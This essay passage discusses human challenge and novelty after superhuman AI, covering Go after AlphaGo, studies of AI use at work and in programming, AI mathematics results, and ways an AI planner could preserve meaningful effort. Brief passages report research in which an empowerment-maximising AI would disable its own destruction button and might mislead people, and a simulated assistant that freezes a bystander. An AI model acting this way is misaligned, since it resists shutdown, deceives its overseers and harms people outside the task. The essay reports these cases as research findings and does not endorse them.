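AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. At first he seemed more curious than discouraged, and said the program had made him realise he must study Go more. But he retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one again, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. In 2024 he told the New York Times that he had stopped enjoying the game. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean professional association over money, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring.

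Lee Sedol could still have found human opponents who were hard to beat, but he had lost the chance to be the best player, human or machine. Very few people ever have that chance. Most of his colleagues kept playing, and the way they played changed.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to judge each move:

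quality = 100 − (chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

If the program's move would give a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gives 50.5 per cent, the player scores 98.5. To measure novelty, the researchers looked for the first move in each game that made its sequence of play different from every earlier game in the records. The earlier that move came, the more novel the game. They studied only the first sixty moves, because players seem to learn mostly about the early game from AI.

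Quality had hardly changed in 66 years, and it rose sharply after 2016. Novel moves also came earlier. Before then, a new move was on average worse than a familiar one, but afterwards the gap nearly closed. Here are the averages in percentage points, compared with a familiar move before AlphaGo, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game:

| | Familiar move | New move |
| --- | --- | --- |
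| Before superhuman AI | 0 | −0.61 |
| After superhuman AI | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had just memorised the program's moves. When they excluded the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total, the rest had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, although by move 21 about 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. Players also responded better when their opponent had just departed from the program's line. When the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AIs to the earlier records, so that copying a machine would no longer count as novel, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

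This before-and-after comparison can't prove that AI caused the improvement, but it is hard to think of another event in Go in 2016 that would explain it. The researchers worked at universities and declared no conflicts of interest. It is less clear whether professionals became more varied or more alike. They weren't all copying one new opening exactly, because then new moves would soon have come later in the game again. But they could still have come to share a style. After 2017 many professionals took up an early corner invasion that teachers used to discourage, and games can look much alike even when their exact sequences of moves are new.

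Losing to a machine seems to have been good for people who wanted to learn about Go. AlphaGo gave professionals plenty of new and complex ideas to study after decades in which they had barely improved. We can't tell from the records whether they enjoyed the game more, though Lee Sedol evidently didn't.

### When the easy way is allowed

Chess players aren't allowed to consult an engine during a game, but employers often want their staff to use AI. Workplaces therefore show what happens when people can avoid a challenge and it is acceptable to do so.

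Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues published four experiments with more than 3,500 people in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Some participants used ChatGPT for one task, such as writing a performance review, and then did a different task alone, while others did both tasks alone (Braun 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). According to *Research*, the team's own summary reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, AI made the reviews longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when people who had used it moved on to the task without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11 per cent on average and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. Both measures stayed about the same for people who had worked alone throughout.

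People felt bored during the task they did themselves. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's suspicion that having an easy way round a challenge diminishes it, even for someone who isn't using the easy way at the time. But the researchers chose small tasks, and nobody's career depended on the results. Perhaps the second task felt dull only by contrast with the first, and the boredom would soon have passed.

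Just believing that an AI did the interesting part of a task can affect people a little. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment that labelled creative work as either an AI's or a person's. The AI label lowered people's sense that the task was meaningful by a tiny 0.07 standard deviations. It also lowered the share who volunteered a slogan of their own by 3.4 percentage points, a more notable drop because only about 26 per cent volunteered one at all.

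By contrast, *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which generative AI raised university students' motivation. The results may not conflict, because students still have something to do when AI explains a hard problem, but not when it does the writing for them. Consistent with this, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* concludes that people who play a passive part in the early creative stage can end up less satisfied and with worse work, and that stronger writers may suffer more from being left out.

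### Learning to program with help

The best evidence on skill comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment with 52 people who already knew the programming language Python. They were given two tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The study is not independent of the AI industry, because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, employs Tamkin and ran the fellowship under which Shen did the work. However, its main result does little to promote AI.

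In Shen and Tamkin's study, the group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. They weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the AI. The difference in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

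How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal:

| What people did with the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
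| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so keener learners may simply have asked better questions. But the pattern is plausible. The people who asked only about concepts ran into many errors and solved them on their own, and they finished almost as quickly as anyone.

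The people who used AI and those who didn't both said they had enjoyed the tasks a lot. Those without AI found the tasks harder and felt they had learned more. A hedonist can therefore say that the AI group lost nothing during that hour, even though they missed much of what there was to learn. If that is typical, people won't be able to tell from their enjoyment when using AI to bypass a challenge deprives them of complex novelty.

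In the first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, the researchers warned participants more firmly, and about 25 per cent still used it. These were paid workers with no particular love of Trio, so the rates may not hold for people who solve crosswords for pleasure.

### Engineers who build the thing that replaces them

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August of that year and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier, and thought it made them about 50 per cent more productive. These percentages deserve little weight, because the company was studying its own product, people answered under their own names, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. The models have also improved a lot since then. The staff's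 remarks are more useful, because several are unflattering.

At that point people could still choose which tasks to hand over, and they tended to keep the ones they enjoyed. One engineer was less inclined to use Claude when a task looked exciting. On average, the engineers estimated that 44 per cent of their work with Claude was on tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed. They considered which tasks they would miss as well as which ones Claude did best, though an economist would expect them to hand over the tasks Claude did best. They could do this because Claude wasn't yet much better than they were at everything.

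The engineers differed in how much they valued the craft of programming. One who had programmed for 25 years said an era was ending, and that feeling competent was a core part of the satisfaction. Another missed the "zen flow state" of tidying up code but would gladly give it up to get more done. A third had expected to be scared or bored but was excited, having discovered that "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code".

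That last engineer had been wrong about what he or she valued, and learned this only because of a machine. Under what Bostrom calls deep redundancy, in which even leisure loses its practical point, everyone would face the same test of what they value.

A few engineers occasionally chose not to use Claude, to keep their skills sharp. They needed those skills to check Claude's work, so this was training more than play. Others missed being needed. One senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues no longer came with questions, but admitted that the juniors now got better answers and learned faster.

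### What AI had proved by late 2026

Mathematics is the hardest of the four fields to judge, because claims were publicized before they were checked. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found existing solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

The next big claim held up much better. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. He thought that, among n points on a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only very slightly faster than n. Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that the model found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the best known ones by a polynomial factor, so the number grows like n raised to some fixed power above 1. The Decoder's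 *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. This is better evidence than praise that they understood the proof, because they couldn't have built on it otherwise.

Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic tweeted in July that a Claude model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. Such a claim is easy to check, because a counterexample only has to be a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and which sends two different points to the same place. In August OpenAI announced results on ten more problems. In September it claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations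 of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the solution took 88 hours, plus 17 to put the proof in a form a computer could check.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and a step towards the Riemann hypothesis.

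By the next day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. That left 719. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* says about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. A proof that passes is almost certainly valid, but Lean can't check whether somebody has translated the original question correctly, or whether the result is new or interesting.

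Press accounts disagree about whether an advisory group had confirmed OpenAI's results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times Australia reported that it hadn't endorsed them. The second account seems more likely, since the group was advising on how to publish the results, and nobody could have refereed hundreds of papers in the time available. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes the group as independent but notes that OpenAI set it up.

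Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others could use the model. His doubt is about how the proofs were found, which doesn't affect whether they are correct. But the method matters here, because a model that needs experts to steer it hasn't pulled ahead of mathematicians.

The latest claim is the largest and the least checked. Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* reports that on 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic said he had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The proof is about 250,000 pages long and would take one person almost seven years to read at a hundred pages a day.

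By late November, outsiders had fully understood a few of these results and computers had checked many more, but much of the rest was supported only by OpenAI's or Anthropic's claims. Even if half of those results turned out to be wrong, machines would still have solved many problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

### Does it still feel worth doing?

Some mathematicians have taken AI's progress in their field very badly. Bigganchinta's *বিশ্বজুড়ে গণিতবিদেরা কেন কাঁদছেন*, a Bengali article about why mathematicians are crying, reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, wept loudly enough to wake his daughter and said that his field of research had been destroyed. Steven Strogatz of Cornell described excitement at some moments and deep grief at others. Just after winning a Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team.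 He told Understanding AI that machines would very soon be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do".

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, twice spent considerable time on a problem and then saw a publicly available model solve it at the first attempt. The Decoder quotes him as calling this "very strange and not particularly pleasant". In 2000 he predicted a golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of mathematics, but said it probably wouldn't last long.

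In 2025, Wouter van Doorn, who works on Erdős's problems alongside a day job, hurried to solve some of them himself before AI could. He told Quanta Magazine that he was still better than the machines but might not be for long, and that he wanted to finish his projects while he could because "I want them to be mine". A month later he had made progress on one of them without AI.

A reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than twenty mathematicians at their world congress in July 2026 and was surprised by how many were optimistic, at least about the near future. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London used an AI model to do weeks of routine work in a day, and felt like the conductor instead of the whole orchestra. According to Willison (2026), Terence Tao foresees large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work.

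Saha and Tao's hope depends on machines remaining worse at some part of the work that people enjoy. That was also true of chess in the years after Deep Blue, when a person with a computer could beat a computer alone. Then the engines improved until the person added almost nothing.

A separate reason for optimism is that mathematics may be mainly about understanding. The Nautilus article, by a mathematician with 45 years in the field, argues that mathematics is about understanding why a proof works and carrying the idea somewhere new. The Arizona Daily Star's *Is AI going to kill math?*, also by a research mathematician, quotes William Thurston, who said thirty years ago that people usually want understanding from mathematics, not a list of answers. If that's right, the best part of the work remains after a machine proves a theorem, because nobody can understand the proof for somebody else.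 Mathematicians would have more to learn than ever, as Go players did.

This is convincing about complex novelty, but much would still be lost. Mathematicians became researchers partly to do more than understand other people's proofs, as students do. Understanding a proof also teaches less than developing one. In *Millennium Pastimes*, Alberto summarises Tao's view that struggling with a problem changes the mathematician, and that much of a proof's value disappears without the struggle. Alberto thinks experts would rather develop one proof fully themselves than learn ten afterwards. Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers learned more by fixing their own errors is a small piece of evidence that this isn't just nostalgia.

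An Arizona Daily Star article adds that a free society needs people who can check what machines tell it about elections or medical treatment. That is a good reason to train mathematicians, but it wouldn't console Duminil-Copin much, since he presumably didn't go into mathematics to check what machines say.

All these people spoke within months of the shock, some within days. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov suspected that people had secretly helped it, but twenty years later he wrote a largely hopeful book about working with machines. Both the mathematicians who wept and the cheerful ones may also feel differently by 2030.

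### A rival can't be replaced, but a proof can

Chess may nevertheless be a poor guide to what happens next in mathematics. People hold chess tournaments to find out which of the entrants plays best, and a machine that beats them all doesn't answer that. But a proof settles an open problem for everybody, whoever finds it, so once the model had settled Erdős's question about distances, nobody else could be the first to do so.

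Games also start afresh each time, and two people who play chess tonight will probably reach a position nobody has seen before, however many games others have played. But a theorem can be discovered only once, so each one a machine proves first leaves one fewer for people to discover.

A chess player who secretly gets moves from her phone is cheating her opponent, but a mathematician who gets a lemma from an AI and says so cheats nobody, because her readers wanted the lemma. If she refused the help, her research would become a game in Suits's sense. She would keep the challenge and most of the novelty, but she would no longer be telling the world something it didn't know.

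Mathematics already has a sport in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where school students solve problems whose answers the organisers know. AI systems have performed at gold-medal level on these problems, but that does not diminish a student's achievement in beating other students. Chess professionals live off spectators, sponsors and pupils, but it is hard to imagine many people paying to watch a mathematician work on operator algebras for four years. Universities pay for research because they want theorems and teachers. If AI can produce each theorem with three hours of computing, they may employ mathematicians only to teach.

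Programming is in the same position as research, or a worse one, since even fewer people want code for its own sake. It also has no federation to protect engineers who liked getting into a flow state while tidying code.

But the division also runs within fields. Lee Sedol still had plenty of human rivals, but he quit because beating them no longer meant that he played the best Go in the world. His motivation was closer to a researcher's. Similarly, someone who proves theorems in their spare time for the pleasure of seeing why they are true, and doesn't mind that others proved them first, has lost very little to OpenAI's model.

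## Ways to keep challenge and novelty in a world run by AI

Chess players kept their game alive by agreeing to exclude engines, and people could protect other activities in the same way. An AI planner could also run the world by fixed rules, set trials for people, work to increase their options, make them more capable over time, or change their feelings so that being unnecessary doesn't hurt. Nobody has tried any of these six arrangements on a whole society run by an AI planner, so the evidence comes from small experiments, games and communities that have rejected a technology.

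### Keeping AI out by agreement

*31 Laws of Fun* by Yudkowsky recommends that people keep vastly superior minds "way off their playing field". Sports federations already keep some equipment out of competition. Swimmers in polyurethane suits broke 43 world records at the 2009 world championships in Rome, and the sport's federation banned the suits from the start of 2010 because it wanted races to compare the swimmers' own abilities.

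The Old Order Amish of North America apply the idea to a whole way of life. Each church district sets its own rules, and members consider how a device would affect their community before accepting it. Many districts allowed telephones but kept them out of the house, often in a shed at the end of the lane, so that people could call a doctor but would still visit their neighbours. Roughly 85 per cent of young people choose to join the church as adults. A shared refusal can therefore last for generations, although most Amish children leave school at about fourteen and may know little about the alternatives.

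Excluding AI deprives people of its help. Even an Amish farmer goes to a modern hospital for a burst appendix. A village that kept out AI doctors would make its human doctor's work matter again, but some patients would die who could have lived. If an AI doctor waited outside the village for emergencies, those patients could be saved, but lives would no longer depend on the human doctor. Exclusion is therefore most attractive where failure does little harm, as in cooking or choral singing. Politics may be an exception, since people could let an AI describe a law's effects but keep it out of the vote, and accept that they will sometimes choose badly.

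### A shortcut that nobody takes

People who agree to exclude AI from an activity still know that they could use it. Yudkowsky imagines a video game in which a corridor beside every level leads past all the enemies to the goal and gives the player everything she would have earned by fighting. She never uses it, but she can always see it. He thinks the game would be less fun, because with every alien she shot she would know there was an easier path. A planner that will do anything on request offers such a bypass around every challenge in life.

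The evidence for this is mixed. People in the workplace experiments were bored by a task they did alone after using ChatGPT for another, but they had used the shortcut, not just had it available. A railway has run to the summit of Snowdon in Wales since 1896, and hundreds of thousands of people still walk up every year. *Celeste*, a very hard video game from 2018, has a menu that lets players slow the game down or make themselves invincible, and many finish the game without using it. Perhaps a bypass does less damage when it provides something plainly different from the challenge, as a train ride does, than when it provides the same result, as an AI does when it produces a proof.

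Later studies have also weakened some of the psychology Yudkowsky relied on. He cited research suggesting that extra options make people less happy, and an experiment in which people who resisted a cookie did worse on later mental tasks. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and two colleagues pooled 50 experiments on choice and found an average effect close to zero. Twenty-three laboratories looked for the loss of willpower in 2016, using a different task, and found almost none. So a planner needn't assume that every option people refuse harms them.

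MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers* summarises Yudkowsky's worry about a world with temptations so dangerous that one failure of resolve in a lifetime could leave someone permanently addicted or with a badly edited brain. Resolve is poor protection, because someone with a one in 10,000 chance of giving in each day would still have about an 84 per cent chance of giving in at least once in fifty years. People can protect themselves in advance without restricting anyone else, as gamblers do when they ask casinos to bar them.

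Choosing not to use a shortcut is enough to preserve a challenge only if other people's use of it leaves the challenge intact. A crossword is just as hard for you if your neighbour looks up the answers. But one player with a hidden phone spoils a chess tournament for the others, and once someone publishes a proof of an open problem, the problem is no longer open for anyone.

People may also want a rule because each is under pressure to use the shortcut. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1973 that ice hockey players went without helmets to keep a small advantage, though many would have voted to make helmets compulsory. Similarly, office workers who would rather write their own reports may use AI because their colleagues do. A collective rule would give these workers what they want, but it would be worse for any colleague who likes having AI write her reports.

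A milder custom would often be enough. Newspapers print the solution to a crossword the next day, and film fans warn one another before giving away an ending. An AI could similarly ask whether someone wanted a hint or the answer, so that the answer was still available but people had to choose it.

### Rules that don't bend

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky suggests that a planner could improve the rules of the world and then leave people alone. He expects people to pray to anything that resembles a god, but they don't pray for gravity to ignore their aeroplanes. They understand that gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so they learn how it works and use it for their own purposes. Better rules might make the penalties for mistakes more proportionate. In an example from *31 Laws of Fun*, someone could still get a painful blister from a hot stove, but a two-second lapse of attention couldn't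 put her in a wheelchair for life.

People can't plan around rules they don't understand. Yudkowsky thinks modern legal systems have this problem, since nobody can know all the regulations. A comment on the essay proposes that one person should be able to read the entire law in a month. Another commenter doubts that the rules of a much better world could be so simple. For example, whatever enforces a rule that no accident should cripple anyone has to recognise accidents, and may need to be intelligent to do so, in which case people would still be living under an alien mind. A reply points out that people can predict judges fairly well, although judging is complicated, because people and judges think in similar ways. A rule that uses human ideas such as "accident" might therefore be easy to live with even if nobody understood how it was enforced.

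A more serious difficulty is that if the planner can predict how each life would go under every possible set of rules, choosing the rules also means choosing the lives. If it picked the rules under which a particular woman would become a surgeon, then by Yudkowsky's reasoning about the guaranteed million dollars, it would have steered her life as much as if it had arranged each day. To avoid this, it would have to choose the rules without looking at individual lives, as people in Rawls's theory of justice choose principles without knowing who they will be.

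Fixed rules will also leave some people in trouble that the planner could prevent by making an exception. Each exception would be kind, but after enough of them people would have good reason to start appealing to the planner for help.

### Trials tuned to the person

A planner could instead give each person tasks at the right level. Video games have done this for years. In *Left 4 Dead* (2008), a program called the Director estimates the players' stress and holds back the zombies for a while after it peaks. *Resident Evil 4* (2005) quietly makes the game easier for players who keep dying.

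Su Xue and colleagues at the games company Electronic Arts reported in 2017 that adjusting the difficulty of a mobile puzzle game raised engagement by up to 9 per cent. But the study measured engagement by how much people played, which matters more to the company than to the players. And if people enjoy hard tasks largely because they learn from them, a planner that adjusted only the difficulty might keep them busy without doing them much good.

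Tuning can also cut the link between effort and result. Suppose a game adjusts itself so that everyone wins 70 per cent of the time. Players who practise meet stronger enemies and players who get lazy meet weaker ones, so they all win equally often. As with the guaranteed million dollars, the result is the same whatever they do. In *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* (2006), enemies grew stronger along with the player, until ordinary highwaymen wore some of the rarest armour in the game. Players complained that there was little point in improving, and some wrote modifications to remove the feature.

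Chess websites tune difficulty without causing this problem. They pair people with similar ratings, so most players score about half the available points however good they are, but a player who improves can see her rating rise. Under the standard formula, a player who has gained 300 rating points can expect to score about 85 per cent against someone at her old level.

Chess players, however, know the level they are playing at. A climber who found out that the planner had been moving the holds closer together would have to wonder how hard every climb she was proud of had really been. If the planner told people the level and let them choose another, tuned trials could be much like lessons with a good teacher, who picks the next problem because it contains an idea the pupil hasn't met. The trials would still have little consequence, because the planner set the problems and could just as well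 have left them out.

### What a planner may leave unsolved

The British philosopher John Hick defended God in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966) by arguing that a world without difficulty would be bad for people. In his view, God made people unfinished, and they can become good only through their own choices in a world with real hardship and danger. He called this soul-making, a phrase he took from Keats. Hick asked readers to imagine a world that prevented every injury, where someone who fell from a height would float to the ground. Such a world would have no reliable laws of nature, and nobody in it could be brave or generous because nothing would be at stake.

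Hick knew that suffering often crushes people instead of improving them, and that some die before they can learn anything. He appealed partly to mystery and partly to an afterlife in which soul-making continues until everyone reaches a good end. A planner can't promise anyone an afterlife, so it has much less excuse than Hick's God for allowing suffering. It also has less need to allow it, because skill and discovery don't require real danger, though courage and compassion may. A violinist, for example, can fail at a concerto without anybody getting hurt.

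An AI planner should prevent some harms whenever it can, even if they would challenge people. These include killing, torture, crippling accidents, hunger, serious disease, the abuse of children, and anything that destroys a person's ability to choose. Such harms either ruin the person who was supposed to grow or fall on someone who never agreed to them. An adult climber who understands the risks and refuses rescue in advance is a harder case. Respecting her refusal seems defensible, but she couldn't refuse on behalf of her child. The planner can allow failed exams, lost matches and rejected novels. It can also allow heartbreak, even though it hurts badly, because preventing it would require managing whom people love.

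Withholding a solution is a little different from allowing a harm. A planner that had a cure for cancer would have to hand it over, just as Yudkowsky's researcher would have to accept it. But Yudkowsky also says in *31 Laws of Fun* that telling people truths they haven't worked out for themselves doesn't always help them. There may be nothing wrong with keeping quiet about the answer to a puzzle, though it is much harder to justify refusing someone who asks for it.

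*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. A helper could tell him where the diamond is, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Yudkowsky judges which of these would help by what Fred would want if he knew more. He proposes that an AI should act on the wishes that people would share if they knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". The AI would leave options open where it couldn't predict those wishes, and would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards something specific.

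This doesn't settle whether a planner should hide answers. Hiding a proof prevents a disclosure, but it also steers mathematicians towards one kind of life, so the AI could describe it as either. Yudkowsky says people shouldn't keep guessing what a friend really wants once the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. He didn't apply this limit to AI, but it would be sensible here. A planner could keep an answer from someone who had asked it to, and give her the answer if she changed her mind.

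### AI trained to increase people's options

Some researchers have tried to build AI systems that increase people's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions affect what happens later. Such a system doesn't need information about what those people want.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, built a programming assistant that writes the obvious next part of a program and then stops. They cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch was. The assistant learned to supply the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. The running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42, so the assistant writes the first three pieces. It leaves the fourth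 to the programmer because the program could go in different directions there.

Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one for fifteen minutes each, without knowing which was which, and 78 per cent preferred the new one. They accepted 8.1 per cent of the new assistant's suggestions, against 6.2 per cent of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The new assistant also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. The study was small and used competitive programming puzzles, and people rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from both assistants.

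The design comes close to what Yudkowsky asked for, since it removes drudgery and leaves the decisions to the programmer. But text that a model can predict may still be new to the person writing it, as a first loop is to a beginner. Better models can also predict more. Ellis and colleagues didn't show the problem to the model they used to measure predictability, and a superhuman model that had seen the problem might predict the entire solution. The programmer would still decide what to build, but she would have little difficult work left.

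Helping one person can take control away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with walls and boxes. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. Then they checked whether the bystander had less control than she would have had with an assistant that acted at random. Here are the shares of layouts in which she did:

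| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because freeing her did nothing for the user. In another, the assistant froze her whenever she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues count any loss of control, however small, so the percentages don't measure how much control bystanders lost. When they gave the bystander's empowerment equal weight, her control rose in 52 per cent of the layouts where she had previously lost some, and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user achieved less. A planner that served everybody would have to make such trade-offs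 constantly.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a way to make them. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments. They measure a person's power, in bits, by her chances C of achieving each goal she might have:

power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

Someone who can be sure of achieving either of two goals has log₂ 2, or 1 bit, of power. Someone with four possible goals and a 50 per cent chance of achieving whichever one she pursues has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = log₂ 1, or 0 bits. She has less power despite having more options, because none of them is reliable. When the AI adds up power across people, it gives extra weight to those who have the least.

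Heitzig and Potham show that such an AI would limit the number of options it offered, because people make mistakes with long menus. Suppose a woman is twenty times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option. Under the formula, the best menu then has 19 options, and she would get the one she wanted only about 53 per cent of the time. The AI would also tend to make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. So an AI that tried to increase people's power might give them something like fixed rules.

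Power in this sense still differs from challenge. The formula counts every goal equally, so trivial choices can score highly, as they do with empowerment. It also rewards making every goal easy to reach, so an escalator up a mountain would increase the power of everyone who might want to be at the top. The AI would have a reason not to build the escalator only if its list of goals included climbing the mountain unaided.

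Consent is a problem too. According to Heitzig and Potham, the AI would usually let people pause it but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, since people would lose its help for good. They say it might also mislead people about one another when that helped them cooperate. They aren't sure all these effects are undesirable, and they call for independent testing.

An AI trained on users' approval might do worse. *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude and finds a severe risk of distorting someone's picture of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. But among the conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering them got more approval than average. Some people regretted sending personal messages that the AI had written, and one said "it wasn't me". Approval at the time is therefore a poor guide to whether people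 would, on reflection, want a bypass, though some may like to defer.

### Changing people instead of the world

A planner could also raise human ability gradually, whereas the arrangements above leave people as they are. *31 Laws of Fun* recommends that people become smarter fast enough to make sense of their old experiences, but slowly enough to get used to their new intelligence. Childhood already works roughly like this. Gradual growth is probably the best way to keep complex novelty going, since a growing mind can take on problems that used to be hopeless. A planner could also restrict dangerous things to people who are able to make them, because someone who can build a gun herself will know what happens when she fires it.

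Greater ability won't make people needed as long as the planner stays ahead. If human ability doubled every twenty years and the planner's doubled every year, people would fall further behind even as they improved. For people to be needed, the planner would have to stop improving or stop doing the things they had become able to do. People who were happy as they were might also feel pressure to accept upgrades once their friends and rivals had them.

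The remaining option is to change people's emotions so that they don't mind being unnecessary. *31 Laws of Fun* mentions this as the alternative to keeping superior minds from competing with people, though Yudkowsky prefers small mental changes to big ones. Hedonists have the least reason to hesitate, and the change would be a mercy for someone who is miserable because nobody needs her.

But like removing boredom, it would stop the pain without restoring anything people had lost. It would also leave someone content however much she had lost, so her contentment afterwards couldn't show that the change was good for her. Her consent beforehand would count for more. A milder version would change social expectations rather than brains. English gentlemen in 1800 felt no shame at having no job, and the unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they retired, which suggests that much of the pain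 comes from what other people expect.

### Whose idea of fun?

Several of these arrangements would make people do without things they want. Alicorn (2012) objected to this in *Local Ordinances of Fun*, a reply to Yudkowsky's laws on the forum LessWrong. She didn't want to stop people living by their own strength, but it didn't appeal to her and she didn't want anyone to enforce it. She likes to cook and play music with tools that other people have made, and she didn't want to eat bugs for fifty years in a fake savannah while she worked out how to fire pottery. She added that if an AI wouldn't allow people something, they would know that somebody was at fault for programming it with a theory of fun.

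People can resent a planner for its rules in a way they can't resent anyone for gravity, which is a good objection to treating the two alike. One reader joked that Alicorn would have to complete a singing quest before she could play the flute. Another pointed out that this could shut out the best flute players if they couldn't sing. The first reader then suggested fitting the rules to the individual, so that someone who only wanted to play the flute would start with one and earn other things by playing it.

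Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Fun Theory is training in noticing what is wrong with proposed utopias, not a set of rules for an AI to enforce. He thinks it also shows why nobody should write such rules by hand, and that programmers should instead give an AI a way to work out what the rules ought to be.

Nesov is right about the purpose of the essays, but he hasn't fully answered Alicorn. If the AI worked out that people should go without ready-made flutes, she would still have no flute, and she could still blame whoever had chosen the AI's method. A better answer would be to let groups live by different rules and let people move between them. Alicorn could then cook in a modern kitchen while her neighbours dug for clay.

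### The six arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Real effort | Complex novelty | Consequence | Self-steering | Consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping AI out by agreement | Yes | Yes | Mostly within the group | High | Good for members, weaker for their children |
| Fixed rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, short of disaster | High, if the planner ignores its forecasts of individual lives | Weak, since the rules bind everyone |
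| Tuned trials | Yes | Good, if they teach | Little | Low if secret, fair if open | Good only if open |
| AI that increases options | Often less | Uncertain | Some | High | Weak, if people can't remove the AI |
| Raising ability | Yes | Best | Little while the planner stays ahead | Increases | Good if nobody has to keep up |
| Changing emotions | No change | No change | No change | No change | Meaningful only beforehand |

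No arrangement does well on every criterion. Fixed rules preserve most of the goods but bind people who never agreed to them. Members of groups that keep AI out are more likely to have agreed to their rules, but they usually have less at stake. The two approaches could be combined, with fixed rules preventing disasters everywhere and smaller groups deciding how much AI help to accept.

### Mathematicians who ask not to be told

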